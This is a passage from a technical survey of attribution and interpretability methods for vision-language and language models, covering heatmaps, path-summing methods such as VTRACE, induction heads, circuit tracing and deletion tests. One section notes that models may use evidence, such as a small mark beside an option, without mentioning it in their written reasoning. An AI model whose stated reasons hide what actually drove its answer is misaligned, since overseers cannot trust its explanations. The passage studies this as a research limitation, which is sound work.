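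The table gives each method's scores, in per cent, on COCO captions from Qwen2-VL-2B. The object score measures the overlap between a noun's map and the object's outline. The function-word score is the share of the image where the map for a word such as "and" stays below a brightness threshold. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method cannot do well just by leaving every map blank.

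| Method | Object score | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Raw map (same as Grad-CAM here) | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| ERCR | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

ERCR's advantage comes mainly from blanker maps for function words. When Liang and colleagues replaced only TAM's weights with their own, the function-word score rose to 91.43 and the object score hardly changed (27.07). Because these scores measure plausibility, the researchers also ran a masking test with the text held fixed. Hiding the 30% of the image ranked highest by each map reduced the log-probability of object words by 1.96 for the raw map, 2.18 for TAM and 2.40 for ERCR. This improvement is much more modest than the change in the function-word score.

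The subtraction still removes evidence on the object itself. For object words, ERCR kept only 42% of the map's total value inside the object's outline, while removing 83% of the value outside it. This is a particular problem when an earlier word describes the same region, as "grey" does before "cat". Liang and colleagues leave tests on action and relation words to future work. ERCR took 1.93 seconds per caption, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

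Results for TAM also vary between studies. In EAGLE's tests, the brightest point of a TAM map fell inside the object's box 18% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 54% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Liang and colleagues' tests, TAM's object score was about the same on LLaVA-1.5 as on Qwen2-VL-2B (27.65 and 27.37). Some of the difference may arise because EAGLE's measure uses a single point, while Liang and colleagues' score uses the whole map.

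### Information the model has but does not use

TAM and ERCR read what the image tokens contain, which the model may not have used to choose a word. To measure this gap, Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. They also applied the output layer to the image tokens and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to judge whether the correct answer ranked above the alternatives there.

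When the models gave a wrong answer, their internal vectors contained evidence for the right one in an estimated 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Cautious lower bounds, which allow for the probe's mistakes, were 77.5% and 61.0%. A model may therefore call a red traffic light green even though a map for "red" would be bright on the light.

They then increased the attention from text tokens to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that in the first group, the models had failed to use available information. A map of image-token contents therefore needs a further test, such as masking, before it can explain a particular word.

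### One caption, word by word

The caption "A grey cat sits on top of a suitcase" shows what a good method should return for different words. Suppose the model writes "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The invented probabilities below are calculated for the same text, with and without the photograph.

| Token | With photograph | Without photograph | Difference in log-probability | Where the image evidence should lie |
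|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 | The cat's fur |
| cat | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | The cat |
| sits | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | The cat's legs and posture |
| top | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 | The cat and the suitcase together |
| of | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Almost nowhere |
| suit | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | The suitcase |
| case | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 | Very little anywhere |

Explaining "top" requires at least two regions, because neither the cat nor the suitcase alone shows how they are arranged, so a search over sets of regions suits such a word better than a score for each patch. The table omits the first "A", which can depend on the image in the same way as the "a" in "a kite".

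Bousselham and colleagues found a real example of a split word, "suitcase". Their map for "suit" covered a pile of suitcases, while the map for "case" was almost blank. They take this as confirmation that the model predicted "case" from the text. That is likely, but "suit" could also be a complete word, as in a cat lying on a suit, so the photograph might still help the model choose "case". Hiding the suitcases while keeping "suit" in the text would show how much the photograph helps.

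To explain the word "of", a method should return an image map close to zero everywhere and a high score for "top". As with Ramanishka and colleagues' region maps, stretching every map from 0 to 1 can make a 0.01 difference for "of" look as strong as a 3.00 difference for "suit". EAGLE and DEX-AR rescale their maps this way, so a reader also needs EAGLE's influence score or DEX-AR's word weight. TAM scales the image and text scores together, so "top" can appear much brighter than any part of the photograph.

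The photograph may determine whether a model continues "a bowl" with "of soup" or "on a table", so a method should not leave "of" blank simply because it is a preposition. TAM's evaluation counts "and" and "the" as function words but excludes prepositions because they can describe location. Its function-word score therefore does not measure how well a method handles "of".

The photograph also indirectly affects "of" in the cat caption, because it led the model to write "top". A map that holds the earlier words fixed leaves out this effect, whereas *Tracing the Evidence* follows such effects through the generated text.

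## Reasoning before the answer: tracing image evidence through generated text

Many multimodal models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A model might describe a man's uniform, mention a badge, conclude that he is a police officer and then give its answer. By that point, the text contains almost all the information needed to answer. An attribution that holds this text fixed therefore assigns most of the credit to the model's own words and little to the photograph. This correctly describes the last step, but finding which part of the photograph led to the answer also requires tracing the photograph's influence through the reasoning.

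*Tracing the Evidence* presents VTRACE, a method for following that influence. Its scores for direct contributions gave the image only 0.7% of the credit for an answer, and gave 58% of a generated token's credit to the 20 tokens just before it. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in a text-only model. In their pilot study, which used a single example, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as it grew longer, and the attribution found fewer of the important words in the prompt.

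### Direct contributions between tokens

VTRACE runs the model once over the image, the question and the finished response. It then builds a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the direct contribution of an earlier token $i$ to a later token $j$. A token can be an image patch, a word of the question or a generated word.

Like Kobayashi and colleagues' method, VTRACE combines attention weights with value vectors. In each layer, an attention head adds $\alpha_{ji} f_i$ to position $j$, where $f_i$ is the source's value vector after the head's output matrix. If $\Delta_j$ is everything that attention adds to position $j$ in that layer, the entry is

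$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ji}\,\langle \tilde f_i, \Delta_j\rangle\big)}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

The dot product $\langle \tilde f_i, \Delta_j\rangle$ is large when the source's vector points the same way as the total update. The formula sets negative results to zero and averages over the $L$ layers.

The tilde means that VTRACE first subtracts the average vector of all image patches from each patch, and the average vector of all question words from each question word. Suppose two patches have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the update is (3, 4). Their dot products with the update are 19 and 11, so both patches seem to matter. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The dot products are now 4 and −4, so only the first patch keeps a positive score. VTRACE does not subtract an average from generated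 words.

### Adding up every path

The next step adds the contributions that pass through generated words. VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, multiplies the entries along each path, and adds up the paths. Take one image patch, one reasoning word and one answer token:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patch to reasoning word to answer | 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.80 |
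| Total | | 0.85 |

A direct attribution would find only 0.05 of this 0.85.

A real response has far too many paths to list. Between the first and last of 1,000 tokens there are $2^{998}$. Matrix multiplication avoids the list, because $\widehat W^2$ contains the totals for all two-step paths, $\widehat W^3$ those for all three-step paths, and so on:

$$R = G + G^2 + \dots + G^{T-1} = (I - G)^{-1} - I, \qquad \text{where } G = \gamma \widehat W$$

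The series ends because tokens contribute only to later tokens, so a path through $T$ tokens has at most $T-1$ steps. Adding $I$ to the series and multiplying by $I - G$ cancels every term except $I$, which proves the closed form. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 discounts longer paths. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the total in the example would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.225. VTRACE applies no discount by default ($\gamma = 1$), which also worked best in the researchers' tests.

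In one example, evidence from an officer's cap reached the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. Many weak paths can together outweigh a strong one. Forty paths of 0.02 each add up to 0.80, but a method that keeps only the strongest path would count 0.02. This is one selected example, and the higher rank is more faithful only if the model really relied on the cap.

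Across all the answers examined, counting paths of up to two steps raised the image's share of the credit from 0.7% to 1.6%. The share rose to 6.2% with paths of up to eight steps and 8.5% with all paths. Some of this rise is probably automatic, since longer paths lead back towards the start of the sequence, where the image is.

VTRACE scores each token by multiplying the token's total contribution to the chosen output by one plus the total contribution it received from earlier tokens. This also credits a token for evidence that only passed through it. A question word can therefore rank highly because of information it collected from the image.

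### Dividing credit between image and text

In earlier methods, question words and answer options often pushed image patches out of the top ranks. VTRACE's last step rescales the text and image groups according to how much each affects the response. It measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls when padding replaces the image ($D_I$), the question ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$).

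Image and question can contain overlapping information, so VTRACE uses Shapley values, which here average over both orders of removal:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I\big)$$

Suppose removing the image causes a drop of 30, removing the question causes a drop of 50, and removing both causes a drop of 60. The image accounts for 30 if it is removed first and 10 if it is removed second, so its share is the average, 20. The question's share, calculated the same way, is 40. If the patches' scores add up to 2 and the question words' scores to 18, VTRACE multiplies every patch score by 4.5. The totals are then 9 and 18, which have the same one-to-two ratio as the shares.

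With two groups, this step takes only three extra runs of the model. It never changes the relative order of the patches, so a heatmap of the image alone looks the same before and after. If either share is zero or negative, VTRACE skips it.

### Results on six benchmarks

The researchers tested VTRACE on six sets of questions about images, including mathematics, university-level subjects and visual puzzles. They compared it with seven other attribution methods, including attention rollout and AttnLRP, and used every method to explain the same complete responses from Qwen3-VL-8B.

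The deletion test blurs image patches and replaces question words with padding in up to 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked. The insertion test starts with all of them obscured and restores them in the same order. With a good ranking, the probability of the original response drops sharply early in the deletion test (a low score) and recovers early in the insertion test (a high score). Neither score depends on whether the top-ranked patches and words make sense to a person.

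VTRACE had the best scores on all six benchmarks. Compared with the strongest baseline on each, it raised insertion scores by 7.1% on average (from about 0.57 to 0.61) and reduced deletion scores by 18.0% (from about 0.22 to 0.18). When the tests altered only the image, the improvements were 6.8% for insertion and 9.3% for deletion. VTRACE did not always lead on other models. With InternVL3.5-8B, attention rollout had a slightly better insertion score for images of visual puzzles (0.622 against 0.617).

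Removing one part of the method at a time shows where the gains come from. "Joint" means the test altered both the image and the question.

| Version | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
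| No rescaling of image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

The sum over paths matters most by far, and the Shapley step adds little. The same sum also improved Information Flow Routes (IFR), an older method that traces contributions through the layers for one output token at a time.

These results are good evidence that VTRACE finds input on which the written response depends, but weaker evidence about how that input led to the answer. The tests keep every generated word fixed and score the whole response, so a patch can do well just because it made a reasoning word likely. They do not show whether the model would have written different reasoning and reached a different answer with the cap hidden.

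### Attribution graphs and FlashTrace

Before VTRACE, Walker and Ewetz used a method called CAGE to add up paths through generated text in text-only models (December 2025). They draw a graph in which every prompt token and generated token is a node and each arrow points from an earlier token to a later one. Any attribution method can supply the arrows' weights, and the sum over paths has the same closed form as VTRACE's. In practice, they worked with whole sentences to reduce computation.

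CAGE differs mainly in its weights. It sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so that the arrows into each generated token add up to one. In the three-token example, the reasoning word has only one source, so that arrow's weight becomes 1. The answer's two arrows become 0.95 and 0.05, and the patch gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 = 1. Because the prompt always receives all the credit, CAGE can show how credit is divided among the inputs but not how much the answer depended on them.

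Without the rescaling, path sums can explode, as Walker and Ewetz found in their own tests. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.05 to every later one, the first token's paths to the last add up to about 784. VTRACE's sums can grow this way because it divides only by the largest entry in the matrix. In this uniform example, VTRACE's factor for incoming contributions exactly cancels the advantage that early tokens get from having more paths to the answer.

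Walker and Ewetz report an average gain of 40% in coverage, the share of a mathematics problem's relevant sentences that receive roughly equal credit. This measure assumes that all those sentences matter about equally to the model. On deletion tests, CAGE beat the direct version of the same attribution method every time, but by a smaller average of 11% to 16%.

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, follows fewer paths. It treats the answer as one target by adding up the vectors of its tokens, and measures how much each earlier token contributed to that sum. The reasoning words then become a second target, each weighted by the credit it received in the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second traces 30% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%. The other 63% remains with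 the reasoning words, and FlashTrace leaves it out unless the user adds more passes.

| Method | Paths followed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | All paths | Contributions are positive, add up to one for each generated token and multiply along a path |
| FlashTrace | Direct paths and, by default, those with one stop in the reasoning | One weighted sum can stand for all the reasoning words |
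| VTRACE | All paths | Contributions are positive and multiply along a path; image and text need separate scales |

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a 5,000-token response, compared with more than 38 minutes for IFR. But the evidence that its second pass helps is weak. On questions that require several reasoning steps, the deletion score was 0.127 without the second pass and 0.128 with it, where lower is better. A related score that also accounts for the size of the attributions improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as significant. A slower version that traced every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 on deletion, so combining the tokens loses some information.

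FlashTrace's advantage in finding known evidence also depends on how it is measured. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments hidden in other text. Pan and colleagues found that the top tenth of tokens ranked by FlashTrace included 70% of the relevant ones, compared with 14% for IFR. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked only the tokens in the passage itself, and IFR then found 81% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 72%.

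### Multiplying contributions

All three methods assume that contributions compose linearly. If a patch supplied 80% of what a reasoning word received, it gets 80% of the credit for whatever that word passed on. Suppose the position of "badge" received the badge's colour from one patch and its shape from another, and the answer used only the shape. If the colour patch contributed more to "badge", the product would give it most of the credit, even though it contributed nothing to the answer.

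VTRACE also simplifies by averaging over layers before it multiplies. A path can then combine a contribution to "badge" in a late layer with a contribution from "badge" to the answer in an early one. The model could not have passed information in that order, because the early layer runs before the late one.

Positive weights also cannot represent evidence against a word. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative weights, but the signs flipped repeatedly along the paths and erased the credit of important sentences. They describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. Pan and colleagues similarly say that their scores measure how much information a token carried, not its direct causal effect, and they rely on deletion tests to connect the two.

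DeltaTrace runs a text model on the original prompt and on one with the chosen tokens masked, keeping the response fixed, and divides the measured change in log-probability among those tokens. It works backwards through the network using the actual change at each operation, rather than multiplying positive shares. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises by 1.6, and DeltaTrace assigns 0.8 to the weight and 0.8 to the value. The tokens' scores can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the measured change.

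Among seven methods, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. An exact total does not guarantee that each share is correct. The equal split between weight and value is a choice, and masking with a different token could produce different scores. Liang and colleagues also kept the response fixed, so their method includes what the reasoning positions carried forward but not how a different prompt would have changed the reasoning.

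### Influence and stated reasons

Even a perfect trace would not show that the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer. The vector at the position of "badge" can hold information that has nothing to do with badges. A strong path from the cap through "badge" to the answer therefore shows that information may have passed through that position, not that the model inferred the man's job from his badge. The model might have reached the answer before it generated the word.

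The generated text can also leave out evidence that affected the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* cites work by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) in which models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues than explicit text cues. A model could, for example, use a small mark beside the correct option and then write a sensible argument without mentioning the mark.

VTRACE may be least reliable in such cases because it traces credit back to the image through the generated text. The researchers compared its maps with the effect of blurring each patch separately. On a photograph of a snooker player, VTRACE found the important balls but also highlighted the player and the edge of the table. AttnLRP matched the measured effects better. The researchers suggest that VTRACE can miss important regions that the reasoning does not clearly reflect.

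A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a stated reason by changing that part of the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model still answers "police officer" after the researcher removes the sentence about the badge, the answer did not need that sentence. Hiding the badge in the photograph and letting the model write everything again would test the total influence of that part of the image, including its effect on which reasons the model writes.

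## Explaining why a model attends where it does

VTRACE and the other path-tracing methods take attention weights as given. They can show that information about a badge passed from the image into the word "badge", but not why the model attended to the badge. Researchers who want to explain the weights usually start by splitting an attention head into two parts.

### Where a head attends and what it carries

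Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, combined a head's four matrices into two. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. Leaving out the scaling factor, the head computes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The query-key part, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The value-output part, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what position $i$ receives from $j$. The two parts can use different information in $x_j$.

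Where an attention head attends and what it carries from there are determined separately, which can cause errors. In a model with one layer, a head that attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The head carries the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

The split also explains why researchers often freeze attention weights. If they record the weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the logits of a model with only attention layers become a linear function of its input tokens. LRP methods that treat attention weights as constants use the same simplification.

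### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found heads that complete repeated sequences, which they called induction heads. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The simplest version of the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. The vector at "Sally" now also records that "Aunt" came before it.
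2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding "Aunt", so most of the weight goes to "Sally".
3. The value-output part carries "Sally" to the current position and raises its logit.

The weight on "Sally" therefore depends on the word before it, while the effect on the output depends on "Sally" itself. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word patterns could not help.

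An attention map of the induction head is informative here because the head copies the token it attends to. But the map doesn't show that the head attends to "Sally" because of the first "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient can miss this too. The derivative of a weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. So as the weight on "Sally" approaches 1, the gradient attribution to "Aunt" shrinks.

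Some induction heads in larger models do more than copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one in a 13-billion-parameter model that also helped with translation. When a text appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. It didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the researchers suspect that later layers process its output further. Its attention weights alone are therefore a less complete explanation than those of a head that copies.

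### What happens without them

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, such as examples in a prompt, without further training. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they removed induction heads from small models with only attention layers, almost all of this improvement disappeared. They consider the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward networks, and they did not run the test on their largest models.

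Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models on tasks such as recognising whether four letters follow the pattern A B A B. They selected the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, about ten of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. In one test they replaced these heads' outputs with averages, and in another they left the heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

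| Task | Full model | Induction heads removed | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (A B A B) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Recursion (A B B B) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Centre-embedding (A B C B A) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

On the letter tasks, blocking one pattern of attention hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, so most of what these heads contributed depended on their attending to those particular tokens. On word pairs, removing the heads had a small effect with ten examples, but with five it reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%.

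Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that part of the effect in such tests may come from function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads behave like both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers spared the strongest function-vector heads when they removed induction heads from 12 models. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy on tasks with examples about as little as removing random heads did. In all but the smallest models, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models and finds that removing induction heads has a larger effect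 later in the text.

Attention is also just one part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how well eight small models copied repeated text. In the smallest, Pythia-70m, removing the strongest induction head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

### Circuit tracing

Induction heads were easier to explain than most attention heads because researchers could guess what the queries and keys represented. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a more general method, which breaks a model's activity into features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as the name "Sally". To find these features, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute has up to 30 million features,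 of which only about a hundred are active at any one token.

For a given prompt, the method draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and "error nodes", which stand for activity that the features fail to reproduce. The arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

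The arrows are linear only because the method freezes the attention weights. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph showed arrows directly from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally". These arrows are correct, but they don't explain why the model chose that name from the text. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

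### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in the missing step. Suppose the vector at the query position is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. Multiplying out the score gives

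$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Each term in the double sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same formula and separates the activations, which depend on the prompt, from the factor in brackets, which is fixed after training. Researchers can therefore calculate, without running a prompt, which features tend to attract each other.

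In an invented example, the query has a feature for names of aunts and uncles with activation 2. The key at "Sally" has the same feature with activation 1.5 and a feature for names in general with activation 1. If the factors in brackets are 1 and 0.5, the two feature pairs contribute 3 and 1, so the score is 4. The key at "Emma", another name, has only the general feature and scores 1. If these are the only two positions the query can attend to, "Sally" gets 95% of the attention. Without the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", both names would score 1 and get 50% each.

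Kamath and colleagues found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first identified the heads that carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". For an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ in the next layer, the contribution of one head is

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_{OV}\, v_s\big)\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. This formula combines the weight with what the head carries and how that affects the target. The scores of the main heads came from two kinds of match, one that favoured any name and one that favoured names of aunts and uncles.

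They also looked at how information about the first "Aunt" reached "Sally". The heads responsible attended from features for first names to features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". So the content of the words contributed to the attention weights, although the analysis left out the effect of position.

To test the explanation, the researchers weakened the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in the query-key part of the chosen heads. The model stopped writing "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers did not change the value-output part, so the effect came from the attention weights. The intervention needed about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of all other heads was frozen.

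In another case, the model seems to answer a question mainly through its attention scores. It answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another group did so when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

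### Limits of the feature-pair method

The formula explains a score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions. If "Emma" also scored 4 in the invented example, "Sally" would get only 50% of the attention, although the explanation of its score would be the same. The method calculates scores for every position, including pairs that lower them, but researchers must still find the important ones by hand.

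Error nodes can also hide part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model attended to the option "1945" because of features that marked it as correct. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computed those features. They also warn that many pairs contribute to a score, so describing only one or two leaves a lot out.

A head can also have different roles in different texts, so Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduced a tool for examining a head across a wide range of text. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a small number of interpretable directions in which queries and keys match, such as directions for categories of meaning, and divide the attention score among them. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability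 research, now offers graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that list the feature pairs behind each attention unit.

### Where object information is stored in an image

Explaining an attention weight does not show that the model's output depended on the information that weight carried. Researchers have tested for this dependence in vision-language models by ablating both image tokens and the connections to them.

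In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token. They checked whether the model could still name an object in a description, confirm that it was present, or answer an open question about it. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

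| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Replacing similar numbers of random tokens, or of tokens chosen by integrated gradients, impaired the model less. The information needed to name an object was therefore mostly in the tokens on and around it, rather than in the few long vectors that can summarise a whole image. But Neo and colleagues used only photographs in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it, so the result may not hold when the surroundings are enough to suggest the object.

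### Blocking attention to the image

Attention knockout removes connections instead of tokens. It adds minus infinity to the attention scores of chosen connections, so the softmax gives them zero weight and the remaining weights still sum to one. The vectors at the image positions stay intact. If accuracy falls, the model needed those connections under the conditions of the test.

Neo and colleagues used knockout and found that the last position takes object information from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked access to the object for every token after the image. In LLaVA models, this did the most damage in early to middle layers and little in later ones. The results may differ because question tokens can receive information about the object before the last position uses it.

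*What's in the Image?* (2024) provides evidence that prompt tokens collect information from the image. When only the prompt tokens could attend to the image, the model's descriptions still reached an F1 score of 0.4. The model failed completely when only the generated tokens could attend to the image. An attention map for a generated word can therefore miss image information that arrived through the prompt tokens.

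Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested when Qwen2.5-VL-32B needs the image while it writes. For short answers to counting questions, blocking the question's access to the image reduced accuracy, but blocking the answer's access had no observed effect. When the model reasoned step by step, it needed access during the answer too. On computer-generated scenes, accuracy fell only slightly if the block began after 64 tokens. The model may normally use a connection even if blocking it doesn't reduce accuracy, because other routes can compensate.

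How much the model still needed the image depended on more than the words already written. Osaka and colleagues gave it the same 64-token opening of an answer and then blocked further access to the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% if the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% if they had not.

In the same task, the model had to count objects of one colour in part of a scene. Blocking the image before the model had written down the relevant colours reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no observed effect. The researchers also replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with those from a scene with a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the replacement came before it had written the colours, but not when it came afterwards. The early shift suggests that the model was using the content of the image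 and that the block had not merely disrupted it. Once written, the colours may have replaced the image as evidence, or the model may already have determined its answer.

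## How explanations of generated text are tested

Osaka and colleagues chose which image information to block or replace. The most common tests of a heatmap are similar, but researchers remove whatever the heatmap ranks highest. Other tests randomise the model's weights, use inputs where the evidence is known in advance, or measure what people learn from an explanation. Nearly all these tests began with classifiers and need changes before researchers can use them on explanations of captions.

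### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests alongside RISE. The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and the insertion test restores pixels to an obscured photograph in the same order. Both tests record the label's probability after each step, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A good heatmap has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

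Suppose a model has written "a woman holding an umbrella". A heatmap for "umbrella" ranks five equal-sized regions in the order canopy, handle, hand, street and sky. The table gives invented probabilities of "umbrella". Both tests keep the earlier words fixed and use the same grey filler.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
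| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step covers a fifth of the picture, so its area is 0.2 times the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

$$\text{deletion} = 0.2\,(0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.32$$

$$\text{insertion} = 0.2\,(0.25 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.66$$

A heatmap with the opposite ranking would have these scores the other way round, 0.66 for deletion and 0.32 for insertion.

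The filler used for missing pixels affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier can label an oval region restored to a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that sharper heatmaps get better deletion scores, while more spread-out ones get better insertion scores. It treats deletion as the better test because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

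Covering only a small part of the picture can reduce the risk that the model is reacting to the unfamiliar mask itself. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies go through all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. The stopping point can change how large a method's advantage looks. Liang and colleagues restored the highest-ranked parts of photographs for Qwen2-VL-2B and measured the rise in the log-probability of object words. With 10% of the image restored, the rise was 2.21 for ERCR and 1.79 for the raw map, a lead of 24%, but with 30% restored it was 2.83 and 2.74, a lead of 3%.

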